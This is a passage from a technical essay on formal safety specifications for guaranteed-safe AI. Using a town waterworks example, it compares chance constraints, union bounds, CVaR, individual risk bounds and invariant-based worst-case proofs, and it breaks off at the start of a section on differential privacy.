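The counter also changes which policies are best. A policy that minimizes the probability of ever reaching a harmful state can depend on the current state alone. With a threshold on total harm, the best policy may also have to depend on how much harm has already occurred. Haase and Kiefer give an example that carries over to the waterworks. Suppose the spring injures 1 or 3 residents with equal probability. The system then chooses between a steady treatment, which injures 3 more, and a volatile one, which injures 1 or 6 more with equal probability. The aim is to keep the total at 5 or below.

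Always choosing the steady treatment succeeds half the time, and so does always choosing the volatile one. The best policy chooses the steady treatment after one injury and the volatile one after three, and succeeds with probability 3/4. After three injuries, the steady treatment is certain to break the limit, so the volatile one is the better choice under the constraint, even though its expected harm is higher (3.5 against 3). The constraint counts a total of 9 as no worse than a total of 6, so it also gives the system no reason to prevent further injuries once the total has passed 5.

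Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, found ways to avoid the larger model created by adding a counter, which they observe often makes model checkers run out of memory. Their algorithms work through the budget one unit at a time on a model about as large as the original, reusing the values from the previous unit. The running time still grows with the budget, but memory use does not. The algorithms also compute the probability for every smaller budget, so for a fixed policy one run gives the distribution of total harm up to the chosen limit.

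### The four policies under two limits

Policy A causes more than 10 injuries with a probability of about one in a hundred million, and Policy C with a probability of 0.001. Policies B and D never do, since each injures exactly one person. All four therefore satisfy P(H > 10) ≤ 0.01, even though Policy C can poison the whole town. Policy C would still satisfy the constraint if the town had a million residents and the valve poisoned them all.

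The town might be stricter and require a probability of at most 0.01 that anyone is injured. Under Policy A this probability is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 0.632.

| Policy | P(H > 0) | P(H > 10) | Passes P(H > 0) ≤ 0.01 | Passes P(H > 10) ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.632 | 0.00000001 | no | yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| C | 0.001 | 0.001 | yes | yes |
| D | 1 | 0 | no | yes |

Only Policy C passes the stricter limit. A threshold of zero favours policies that concentrate their harm in as few outcomes as possible, even though it sounds cautious. If the town instead keeps the threshold at 10 and lowers δ to 0.0005, the constraint rejects Policy C and accepts the other three. A chance constraint can therefore distinguish B from C, which an expected-harm bound cannot, but which one it accepts depends on k and δ.

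### Separate and joint limits

A limit on the probability that anyone is injured is a joint chance constraint because it covers all residents at once. The town could instead set a separate limit for each resident, P(h_i > 0) ≤ δ_i. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) traces joint constraints to work by Miller and Wagner in 1965 and notes that separate constraints are easier to handle.

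A separate limit restricts each resident's risk, while a joint limit restricts the chance that anybody is injured. With a separate limit of 0.001 for everybody, Policies A, C and D pass because each resident's risk is exactly 0.001. Policy B fails because one resident's risk is 1. With a joint limit of 0.001, only Policy C passes. Under Policy A, the small individual risks add up to a 63 per cent chance that somebody is injured, and under Policy D they add up to certainty.

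The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, shows how small the individual risks must be to guarantee a joint limit. Let p_i be the probability that resident i is injured and N the number of residents injured. Markov's inequality, applied to N with a = 1, gives

P(at least one injury) ≤ E[N] = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n.

To guarantee a joint limit of 0.001 for 1,000 residents with the same limit for each, the town has to cap each person's risk at 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.000001.

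If we don't know how injuries are correlated, no looser equal cap on individual risk guarantees the joint limit. Suppose a milder version of Policy D injures one random resident with probability 0.001 and otherwise injures nobody. Each person's risk is then 0.000001 and the joint risk is exactly 0.001, so the bound is exact. If injuries were known to be independent, the permitted individual risk would rise only to about 0.0000010005.

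The union bound is very loose when people are injured together. Under Policy C, each resident's risk is 0.001 and these risks sum to 1, but the probability that anyone is injured is only 0.001. The bound overstates this probability by a factor of 1,000 because it counts the same accident once for every victim. A verifier relying on the bound would reject Policy C under a joint limit of 0.001, even though the policy meets that limit. The policy would pass only if the valve stuck with probability 0.000001 or less.

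*Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016), a paper on electricity grids, tightens the bound by using the probability that all the events happen together. Under Policy C, the sum counts this joint event 1,000 times instead of once. Subtracting the 999 surplus counts gives 1 − 999 × 0.001 = 0.001, the correct answer. But this requires knowing the probability that everybody is injured at once. If that is unknown, the paper uses the smallest value consistent with the individual probabilities, which is their sum minus 999, or zero if that is negative. In the town it is zero, so the correction leaves the bound unchanged.

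A model checker that computes the probability of reaching any harmful state can check the joint limit directly, without the union bound. The bound is useful when a single model of everyone would be too large to check, or when separate teams verify separate parts.

### Dividing a joint limit

The individual caps do not have to be equal. The union bound guarantees a joint limit δ whenever δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_n ≤ δ, and choosing the shares is called risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the concept to Ono and Williams and compares it to dividing a scarce resource. The planner allows more risk in places where reducing it would worsen the objective more.

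For example, ten of the town's 1,000 residents may have old pipes that keep each one's risk at 0.00005 unless the town digs up the street. That exceeds an equal share of the joint limit of 0.001, which is 0.000001 per resident. But together the ten use only 0.0005 of the limit, which leaves 0.0005 for the other 990 residents, or about 0.0000005 each. If the waterworks can achieve that by dosing more carefully elsewhere, the town meets the joint limit without digging. The ten then face about a hundred times their neighbours' risk, which a joint limit permits. If the town considers that unfair, it also needs a cap on each person's risk.

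Dividing the limit unevenly does not help with Policy C, because each resident's risk is still 0.001 and the risks still sum to 1.

Control engineers also use the same method to divide risk over time, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still does. But if a vehicle spends five time steps in a forbidden area, the union bound counts the excursion five times. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) compared a policy based on the union bound with one that handles the joint constraint exactly, in simulations of a small vehicle. Both stayed safe with probability 0.9, but the exact policy had a lower average cost. The paper also notes that even the best policy may sometimes violate the safety constraint intentionally. The constraint permits a 10 per cent chance of violation without restricting where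 it occurs, so a policy can break the rule wherever doing so reduces the cost most.

### Several thresholds

Using several thresholds, with lower permitted probabilities for larger harms, makes up for some of the insensitivity to size. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a "societal risk curve", which states how often per year adverse events of each magnitude may occur. The town might require:

- P(H > 10) ≤ 0.01
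- P(H > 100) ≤ 0.001
- P(H > 500) ≤ 0.0001

Policy C passes the first limit, barely passes the second, and fails the third because it has a 0.001 probability of injuring more than 500 people. The other three policies pass every limit. To pass, Policy C would have to make the stuck valve ten times rarer or keep its effects from reaching half the town.

The three limits together also cap expected harm. Because H is a whole number of injuries, E[H] is the sum of P(H > k) for k from 0 to 999. The first ten terms are each at most 1, the next 90 at most 0.01, the next 400 at most 0.001 and the last 500 at most 0.0001. Expected harm is therefore at most 10 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 11.35. Nearly all of this comes from accidents with up to ten victims, which the curve does not restrict.

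Hahn and Hartmanns' algorithms compute the probabilities for all thresholds in one run, so checking extra thresholds for a fixed policy adds little computation. Finding a policy that meets several limits at once is harder. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an algorithm for this, but its running time is exponential in the number of limits.

Between two thresholds, the size of the harm still makes no difference, so an accident with 501 victims is treated the same as one with 1,000. If harm has no natural maximum, nothing restricts its size beyond the last threshold. One could also measure the average harm when the threshold is passed. If more than 10 people are injured, the expected number is about 11 under Policy A and 1,000 under Policy C. In *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017)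 study averages of this kind, such as the expected cost of repairs given that a failure occurs. They find that the best policies may again need a counter, and that checking the average against a limit is PSPACE-hard. CVaR is a stricter substitute for a chance constraint. In *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) present risk measures such as CVaR as a compromise between expected costs, which can be an unreliable guide to safety, and chance constraints, which are difficult to use in training.

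## Bounds on the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits how often harm exceeds a threshold, but not by how much. A bound on conditional value-at-risk, CVaR_α(H) ≤ c, limits the average harm in the worst fraction α of outcomes, so the size of a disaster matters as well as its probability. CVaR is an established measure in finance, where it is also called expected shortfall or average value-at-risk.

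### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk, VaR_α(H), is the smallest number v for which P(H > v) ≤ α. Under Policy A, the probability of more than 3 injuries is 0.019 and the probability of more than 4 is 0.0036, so at α = 0.01 the value-at-risk is 4. The chance constraint P(H > k) ≤ α is equivalent to VaR_α(H) ≤ k.

If harm varied continuously, CVaR would be the average of the outcomes at or above the value-at-risk, which would have a combined probability of exactly α. Injuries come in whole numbers, so those outcomes can have a combined probability greater than α. Under Policy C, the value-at-risk at α = 0.01 is 0. Every outcome is at or above 0, so averaging them all gives the ordinary mean, 1. Averaging only the outcomes above 0 gives 1,000. But the worst one per cent of outcomes consists of the disaster, with probability 0.001, and harmless outcomes with a combined probability of 0.009,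 so CVaR is (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 0) / 0.01 = 100.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give a definition that handles such cases. They treat low payoffs as bad. For harm, with v = VaR_α(H), it becomes

CVaR_α(H) = [P(H > v) × E[H | H > v] + (α − P(H > v)) × v] / α.

The first term includes every outcome worse than v. The second includes just enough of the outcomes at v to bring the total probability to α.

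Some papers leave out this correction. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above the value-at-risk. This definition would give Policy C a value of 1 and hide the disaster. The paper's learning algorithm uses a different formula that avoids this problem.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

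That formula comes from work by Rockafellar and Uryasev, published in 2000. For harm, it is

CVaR_α(H) = min over t of { t + E[max(H − t, 0)] / α }.

The expression max(H − t, 0) is the amount by which harm exceeds t. Raising t by a small amount ε adds ε to the first term and reduces the second by about ε × P(H > t) / α. This lowers the sum as long as P(H > t) is above α, so the minimum is at the value-at-risk, v. Setting t = v gives the definition above.

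For Policy A at α = 0.01, the expected excess over t = 4 is 0.0043. Dividing this by α gives 0.43, so CVaR is 4 + 0.43, or about 4.4. Other choices of t give higher values, such as 5.3 for t = 3 and 5.1 for t = 5.

Because the formula takes a minimum, every t gives an upper bound on CVaR. A verifier can prove that Policy A meets a limit of 10 by using t = 3, without knowing the value-at-risk. This also helps when the world model leaves some choices open. The verifier can fix one t and bound the highest expected excess above t that any way of making those choices could produce. This bound is an expected-harm calculation.

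When harm is a whole number, the expected excess over t equals E[H] minus the sum of P(H > k) for k from 0 to t − 1. Hahn and Hartmanns' algorithms compute all these probabilities for a fixed policy in one run. These probabilities and the mean are enough to calculate the policy's CVaR.

### The four policies and the choice of α

| Policy | CVaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.01 | CVaR at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
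| A | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At α = 0.01, a bound of 10 rejects Policy C and accepts the other three. At α = 0.1, Policy C also passes, because the worst tenth of outcomes includes enough harmless years to lower the average to 10.

Suppose a disaster harms M people with probability p, where p is at most α, and nobody is harmed otherwise. CVaR is then pM / α, so a bound of c permits the disaster if p ≤ αc / M. If the disaster harms all 1,000 residents of the town and c = 10, p can be at most 0.001 when α = 0.1 and at most 0.0001 when α = 0.01.

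For such disasters, only the product αc matters. The town could keep α at 0.1 and lower c to 1, which would restrict the stuck valve as much as α = 0.01 and c = 10. But lowering c to 1 would also reject Policy A, whose unrelated injuries give it a CVaR of 3. A small α with a larger c restricts disasters while leaving more room for ordinary accidents.

At α = 1, CVaR is the mean. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the harm in the worst outcome that has positive probability. For Policy C, it reaches that value at α = 0.001 and stays there for smaller α.

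CVaR also reflects the size of a disaster. If the stuck valve poisoned a town of a million people, Policy C's CVaR at α = 0.01 would rise from 100 to 100,000.

However, CVaR depends only on the probability distribution of total harm. Policies B and D both injure exactly one person in every outcome, so no choice of α and c can separate them. A CVaR bound that protects the town from the stuck valve still accepts the certain injury of one known resident. (One can also average over the worst-off people instead of the worst outcomes, but this is a different measure.)

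### Relations to the mean and to chance constraints

A CVaR bound is stricter than a chance constraint with the same k and α. If CVaR_α(H) ≤ k, then P(H > k) ≤ α. If P(H > k) were greater than α, the worst fraction α of outcomes would all have harm above k, so their average would also be above k, contradicting the bound.

A sufficiently low mean guarantees a CVaR bound. If E[H] ≤ αk, then CVaR_α(H) ≤ k. The proof sets t = 0 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Since harm is never negative, the excess over 0 is H itself, so CVaR is at most E[H] / α, which is at most k. Putting the two results together gives

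E[H] ≤ αk ⟹ CVaR_α(H) ≤ k ⟹ P(H > k) ≤ α.

Neither implication works in reverse. Policy C satisfies P(H > 10) ≤ 0.01 but has a CVaR of 100. Policy B has a CVaR of 1, well below 10, but its mean of 1 is above αk = 0.1. To enforce the CVaR bound through the mean alone, the town would have to cap expected harm at 0.1, which would reject all four policies even though three of them meet the CVaR bound.

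A chance constraint can guarantee a CVaR bound if harm has a maximum, M. Suppose P(H > k) ≤ δ. The excess over k is at most M − k and is positive with probability at most δ, so setting t = k gives

CVaR_α(H) ≤ k + (M − k) × δ / α.

In the town, the constraint P(H > 10) ≤ 0.0001 therefore guarantees that CVaR at α = 0.01 is at most 10 + 990 × 0.01 = 19.9. If harm has no maximum, a chance constraint with a positive δ does not bound CVaR.

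A CVaR bound of c also limits the mean to c, because the average of the worst outcomes is never below the average of all of them. And it restricts larger accidents more tightly. For every a above c,

P(H ≥ a) ≤ αc / a.

For any harm level a above c, P(H ≥ a) must be below α, since otherwise the average of the worst outcomes would be at least a. All outcomes with harm of at least a therefore belong to the worst fraction and contribute at least a × P(H ≥ a) / α to its average. Since that average is at most c, P(H ≥ a) is at most αc / a. With α = 0.01 and c = 10, the probability of at least 100 injuries is at most 0.001, and the probability of at least 1,000 is at most 0.0001. A single CVaR bound therefore limits the probability of exceeding every harm level above c, like a societal risk curve without gaps between thresholds.

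### CVaR as a worst-case expectation

CVaR can also be written as an expectation under a different probability distribution. Let p(ω) be the probability of outcome ω in the world model. Then

CVaR_α(H) = max over q of Σ q(ω) H(ω),

where q ranges over all probability distributions with q(ω) ≤ p(ω) / α for every outcome. Mathematicians call this the dual form. The maximum comes from moving as much probability as the rule allows to the worst outcomes. Under Policy C with α = 0.01, the probability of the disaster can rise from 0.001 to 0.1, which gives an expected harm of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

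These distributions form a credal set, so a CVaR bound is an expected-harm bound that must hold for every distribution in it. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpret such a bound as protection against modelling errors within a given budget. If a policy's CVaR is at most 10 at α = 0.01, its expected harm is at most 10 even if some outcomes are up to 100 times as likely as the model predicts.

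The budget applies to a complete history of the year, and errors on successive days multiply. It therefore allows the true probability of an event to be 100 times the modelled one on a single day, or 10 times on each of two days. But an outcome with probability zero in the model still has probability zero after multiplication, so the bound does not protect against a type of accident that the modellers left out.

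### Separate budgets for separate teams

CVaR is what Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath called a coherent risk measure in a 1999 paper. For harm, coherence means four things:

- If one policy causes at least as much harm as another in every outcome, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a fixed harm m to every outcome raises the risk by m.
- Doubling the harm in every outcome doubles the risk.
- The risk of two harms together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

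Value-at-risk fails the last condition. Suppose a waterworks has two valves that fail independently, each with probability 0.007, and each failure injures 100 people. At α = 0.01, each valve has a value-at-risk of 0. But the probability that at least one fails is about 0.014, so together they have a value-at-risk of 100. Two teams could each verify that their valve has at most a 0.01 probability of injuring anyone, and the waterworks as a whole would still exceed that limit.

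Each valve has a CVaR of 0.007 × 100 / 0.01 = 70. The CVaR of the two together is about 100.5, which is below the sum of 140. The combined CVaR never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs, because the combined calculation must use the same distribution q for both harms, whereas each separate calculation can use the q that is worst for its own harm.

Engineers can therefore divide a CVaR limit into budgets, as they can with a limit on expected harm. If three teams verify CVaRs of 4, 3 and 3 for their components, the total CVaR is at most 10, however the accidents are correlated. As before, each team's figure must describe its component operating alongside the others. Unlike expected harms, though, the separate CVaRs usually add up to more than the total CVaR, so dividing the limit may rule out combinations of components that would have met it.

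### Finding policies that meet the bound

Křetínský and Meggendorfer studied how hard it is to find a policy that meets a CVaR bound in a finite world model. They considered two ways to assign a payoff to a history. In weighted reachability, the payoff depends only on the final state the process reaches. For example, a year might end with no incident, one street poisoned or the whole town poisoned, each with a fixed number of injuries. In mean payoff, the process runs forever and the payoff is the long-run average reward per step.

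For a single measure of harm, both problems take polynomial time. The method for weighted reachability resembles the linear program for expected harm. Its variables describe how often the policy takes each action and how likely it is to end in each final state. The program must also select the worst fraction α of this probability, which requires the value-at-risk, but that depends on the policy. Křetínský and Meggendorfer therefore solve the program once for each possible value-at-risk, since fixing this value makes all the conditions linear. There are few values to try, because the value-at-risk must be the harm in one of the final states. The problem still takes polynomial time after adding a limit on expected harm or a chance constraint.

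Finding a policy becomes NP-hard when there are several measures of harm, each with its own CVaR limit. A separate CVaR limit for each of the 1,000 residents would be such a case. For weighted reachability, the problem is NP-complete if the number of measures can grow with the input, and solvable in polynomial time if that number is fixed. Several limits on expected harm, however, can be handled in polynomial time for weighted reachability. Checking whether a given policy meets several CVaR limits is also easy, since the verifier can test each limit separately.

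### Why mixing policies can raise CVaR

This difficulty arises because CVaR is not linear when a system chooses between policies at random. If the system uses each of two policies with probability 0.5, its expected harm is the average of theirs, but its CVaR can be higher than either policy's.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer give an example that can be restated with two water treatments. The first always injures 5 residents, and the second injures 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nobody. At α = 0.2, both have a CVaR of 5, because the second treatment injures 10 residents in half of its worst fifth of outcomes and nobody in the other half.

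If the system chooses each treatment with probability 0.5, it injures 10 residents with probability 0.05, 5 with probability 0.5 and none with probability 0.45. The worst fifth now consists of the outcomes with 10 injuries and enough of those with 5 to make up the remaining probability of 0.15. CVaR is (0.05 × 10 + 0.15 × 5) / 0.2 = 6.25. The harmless outcomes of the risky treatment no longer lower the average, because outcomes with 5 injuries have replaced them in the worst fifth.

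Randomly mixing two policies never brings CVaR below the average of their separate values, so a system does not need to choose at random if a CVaR limit is the only requirement. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that a policy without randomness or memory is enough for both problems they study.

This changes when there is also a limit on expected harm. Suppose the town allows a mean of at most 4 injuries and a CVaR of at most 8 at α = 0.05. The treatment that always injures 5 people exceeds the limit on the mean, and the risky treatment, with a mean of 1 and a CVaR of 10, exceeds the limit on CVaR. Choosing the certain treatment with probability 0.75 and the risky one otherwise gives a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 7.5, which meets both limits.

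The proof of NP-hardness uses the fact that mixing can raise CVaR. At α = 0.2, a CVaR limit of 5 permits either treatment but no mixture, so it forces a yes-or-no choice. Křetínský and Meggendorfer combine many such choices to represent 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds.

### Harm that accumulates

Weighted reachability counts harm once, at the end. But injuries in a waterworks may accumulate over many days, so the model again needs a harm counter. *On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2020) shows how large this counter must be when weights such as harm are never negative.

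They find a number K for which the probability of total harm above K is less than α under every policy. Any outcome with harm above K is therefore among the worst fraction α. After harm passes K, each additional injury adds to CVaR in proportion to its probability, so the best policy minimizes expected further harm. The counter can therefore stop at K, and the earlier method for weighted reachability solves the rest. The running time is polynomial in the size of the harm values, so it is exponential in their number of digits.

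Unlike a chance constraint, a CVaR objective gives the system a reason to prevent further injuries however high the total already is.

The method fails if weights can be negative, for instance if the town lets health benefits offset injuries. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) shows that the problem is then at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which has been open for decades. The Positivity problem asks whether every term of a sequence is at least zero, given that each term is a fixed weighted sum of the previous k terms. For example, if each term is the previous one minus the one before it, and the sequence starts with 1 and 1, it continues with 0 and −1, so the answer is no. If a sequence has a negative term, a computer can find it by calculating enough terms. But if none has appeared so far, one may still appear later, and nobody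 has found an algorithm that can determine this for every sequence.

Piribauer and Baier construct a world model in which the advantage of one action over another follows such a sequence as the accumulated weight changes. A certain simple policy is optimal exactly when the sequence never becomes negative. An algorithm that could always decide whether some policy achieves a better CVaR than a given value would therefore solve the Positivity problem. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, which makes this difficulty different from NP-hardness, since NP-complete problems have exact algorithms, even if they are slow. Requiring h_i to be non-negative avoids this difficulty.

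### Changing the plan during the year

*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2021) notes that planning with CVaR is time-inconsistent. A policy that is best at the start of the year may not look best later if the system recalculates CVaR from that point with the same α.

For example, suppose the waterworks has an alarm in a given year with probability 0.01 and causes no harm without one. After an alarm, the system can choose a treatment that always injures 10 people, or one that injures 100 with probability 0.05 and nobody otherwise. Let α be 0.01. At the start of the year, the alarm years are the worst one per cent of outcomes, so CVaR is the expected harm after an alarm. This is 10 injuries for the first treatment and 5 for the second, so the system plans to use the second.

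If the alarm sounds and the system recalculates, it considers the worst one per cent of the outcomes still possible. The second treatment now has a CVaR of 100 and the first still has 10, so the system changes its plan. A verifier that applied a limit of 10 in January and again after the alarm would first approve the second treatment and then reject it. The specification therefore must state when the verifier measures CVaR and whether α changes as events unfold.

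The dual form shows how α would have to change. The system keeps a risk level that starts at α. Each day, it multiplies this level by a ratio: the probability of what happened under the worst-case distribution q, divided by its original probability. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) expresses the risk level as α times the product of these ratios and shows that it never exceeds 1. In the example, q raises the probability of an alarm from 0.01 to 1, a factor of 100, so the risk level after the alarm is 1. CVaR at level 1 is ordinary expected harm, which agrees with the original plan.

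### An error in a common planning method

Chow and colleagues added this risk level to the state so they could use dynamic programming, which finds the best action for each state by working backward from the end of the process. Many later papers adopted the method. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can give the wrong answer, however finely one divides the range of risk levels.

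Their counterexample uses rewards, but it converts easily to injuries. Suppose the spring is wet or dry with equal probability, and α is 0.5. A dry spring always leads to 9 injuries. In a wet spring, the system can choose a steady treatment that injures 10 people, or a volatile one that injures 15 with probability 0.4 and otherwise injures nobody. The steady treatment gives a CVaR of 10 for the year, and the volatile one gives (0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.5 = 11.4. Mixing the two cannot lower the CVaR further, so the lowest possible value is 10.

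The decomposition gives 9.6, which no policy can achieve. Let z be the probability that the worst-case distribution assigns to a wet spring, which can be anything from 0 to 1. For a given z, the steady treatment has a worst-case expected harm of 9 + z. The volatile one has 9 + 6z if z is at most 0.4, and 15 − 9z otherwise. The decomposition chooses the less harmful treatment separately for each z and then takes the highest of the resulting harms, which is 9.6 at z = 0.6, where the two treatments are equally harmful.

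A real system has to choose its treatment before the worst distribution for that choice is identified. The worst z is 1 if the system always uses the steady treatment and 0.4 if it always uses the volatile one. The decomposition reverses this order and lets the treatment depend on z.

The error makes the system look safer than it is. If the town set a limit of 9.8, the method would report that some policy meets it, although none does. Hau and colleagues list several papers with incorrect claims of optimality, and note that the error also affects an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest that researchers missed it because the decomposition is correct when the policy is fixed. A verifier that recalculates the CVaR of the finished policy would therefore detect the error, since it would get 10 or 11.4 instead of 9.6.

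Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar decomposition works for value-at-risk, and hence for chance constraints. In that case, the calculation optimizes the policy and the division of the risk level together, so the order of optimization does not matter.

Dynamic programming remains correct for CVaR if the state includes the harm so far instead of the risk level. For a fixed t, minimizing the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula only requires finding the policy with the lowest expected excess over t, which is an ordinary expected-cost problem. The planner solves this problem for each possible t and keeps the policy that gives the lowest value of the formula. Researchers have often considered this inefficient because accumulated rewards can take any value on a continuous scale. In the town, harm is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the planner has to try at most 1,001 values of t.

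## Bounds that hold for each individual

Policy B is certain to injure one known resident, while Policy D injures one resident drawn at random. Total harm H is 1 in every outcome under both policies, so any limit on H either allows both or rules out both. To protect the known resident, a specification has to limit h_i, the harm to person i, for each person separately. It can limit each person's expected harm or their harm in every possible outcome.

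### The individual risk bound

A verifier checks the individual risk bound, E[h_i] ≤ ρ for every person i, by comparing the highest expected harm to any resident with ρ. The highest expected harm is 0.001 under Policies A, C and D and 1 under Policy B, so ρ = 0.01 rejects only Policy B.

In the town, each resident suffers one serious injury or none, so expected harm equals the probability of injury, and the bound is the same as a separate chance constraint for each resident. The two constraints differ when harms vary in severity. If a stomach upset counts as 0.01 of a serious injury, a stomach upset that is certain to happen has the same expected harm as a one per cent risk of serious injury.

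Policy C satisfies the bound because the bound does not limit how many people are harmed at once. The valve could poison the whole town once in a hundred years and still meet a cap of 0.01, however large the town. Adding up the residents' expected harms gives E[H] ≤ n × ρ, so the cap limits total expected harm to 10 in a town of 1,000 and to 10,000 in a town of a million.

Each resident's expected harm is linear in the occupancy measure, just as total expected harm is. The linear program therefore needs only one more constraint per resident, if the world model gives each resident's expected harm for every state and action.

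A system can sometimes meet the bound by spreading risk instead of reducing harm. If the waterworks could choose whom to injure, it could replace Policy B with a yearly lottery among 100 residents, which would satisfy the cap without preventing any injuries. Whether a policy passes also depends on when the verifier checks it. Once Policy D has picked a house, the occupant's expected harm is 1, so a policy that passed in January fails after the draw. Whether the occupant then has a valid complaint depends on whether complaints rest on risks or on outcomes. The length of the period matters too, since a resident who faces a risk of 0.01 every year has about an even chance of injury within 70 years.

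### The individual worst-case bound

The individual worst-case bound requires h_i ≤ τ for every person in every outcome the world model allows, however improbable. Under each of the four policies, somebody suffers a harm of 1 in at least one possible outcome. The bound therefore rules out all four policies if τ is below 1 and permits all four otherwise.

| Policy | Highest E[h_i] | Highest h_i in any outcome | Passes E[h_i] ≤ 0.01 | Passes h_i ≤ 0.5 |
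|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 1 | yes | no |
| B | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | yes | no |
| D | 0.001 | 1 | yes | no |

Policy C would fail even if the valve stuck only once in a billion years. For the policy to pass, the waterworks would have to make the accident impossible in the model, for example by adding a mechanical stop that keeps the valve from opening far enough to poison anyone.

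The bound is more useful when harm comes in degrees. With τ = 0.05, it permits a stomach upset but no serious injury. Nobody's expected harm can then exceed 0.05, and total harm can never exceed 1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

### Proofs that need no probabilities

To verify the worst-case bound, we can label a state harmful if any resident's harm has passed τ, and then show that the policy can never reach such a state. In a finite model, we can check this with a simple search that begins with the possible starting states and repeatedly adds every state that can follow from those already found under the policy, until there are no new ones. If none of these states is harmful, the bound holds. Otherwise, the path to a harmful state shows how the harm could happen.

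The search depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how probable they are. Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih (2023) use a graph of this kind for computer programs in *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private*. The graph has an arrow from one state to another wherever the probability of that step is above zero, and it becomes a probabilistic model only when they add the probabilities. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it avoids the convergence and rounding problems that arise in computing a probability of harm.

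When a model has too many states to search, or infinitely many, engineers look for an invariant. This is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no harmful state, and has no transition leading out of it. If such a set exists, the system can never leave it and so can never cause the harm.

Suppose only chlorine levels above 4 mg per litre can injure anyone, and chlorine reaches the water a day after the system orders a dose. Let x be the current level and p the dose on its way. The sensor may be wrong by up to 0.3, and a dose raises the level by 0.5 to 1.5. The system orders a dose only if the sensor shows less than 2 and no dose is on its way. Residents' use of water may lower the level by any amount, or not at all.

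The condition x ≤ 4 is not an invariant, because a state with x = 4 and p = 1.5 satisfies it and leads to 5.5 the next day. That state never occurs, but the condition doesn't rule it out. The stronger condition x + p ≤ 3.8 works if it is true at the start:

- If the system orders a dose, the true level is below 2.3 and p is 0, so the new sum is below 2.3 + 1.5 = 3.8.
- If it does not, a dose on its way may move from p to x, but the sum cannot increase.

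The level therefore never exceeds 3.8. This argument covers infinitely many states and requires no probabilities for the sensor's errors or the residents' habits. The proof also remains valid if the model includes transitions that cannot happen in reality, although too many of them may make a proof impossible.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several near-term uses of guaranteed-safe AI that have this all-or-nothing form. These include DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

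### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Křetínský and Meggendorfer accept worst-case analysis for models without probabilities, but call it "typically unreasonably pessimistic" for models that have them, because it counts events of probability zero, such as a fair coin never landing heads in infinitely many tosses.

For example, suppose a valve closes with probability 1/2 on each attempt, the system keeps trying until it closes, and residents come to harm only if it never does. The probability that the valve never closes is zero, but this is still a possible path through the model, so the policy fails the worst-case bound. We could fix this by requiring the valve to close with probability 1 instead of in every outcome. But if the system has only 365 attempts, the probability of failure is about 10^−110 rather than zero, so the policy fails the weaker requirement too.

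The case for worst-case analysis is stronger for human behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model as a set of possibilities without probabilities. They note that an accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour would amount to artificial general intelligence. The objection that the verifier ignores probabilities is weak if there are no credible ones.

This reply justifies checking everything residents might do, but not everything a well-tested valve might do. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to use stronger models for its engineered parts than for its social surroundings. A specification could so require E[h_i] ≤ ρ for every possible behaviour of the residents, while assigning probabilities to the valve's behaviour.

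Somebody also has to decide which behaviours to count as possible. If the model includes residents breaking into the plant and drinking from the chemical tank, no dosing policy will pass. If the model excludes this, the proof doesn't cover what happens when somebody does it. I think this choice is often harder to defend than a rough probability, because a behaviour is either in the set or not.

"Worst-case" also has a weaker meaning in reinforcement learning. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who falsify a system's sensor readings within certain limits. Its worst-case constraint caps the expected cost under the most damaging falsification, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a small probability of causing a disaster.

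### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees each individual a limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about them. Companies and governments already use it. Removing names from a dataset isn't enough to protect privacy. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed et al., 2024) notes that birth date, gender and postal code together are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

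The guarantee applies to a program M that takes a dataset and produces a partly random output. Two datasets x and x′ are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. The program is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

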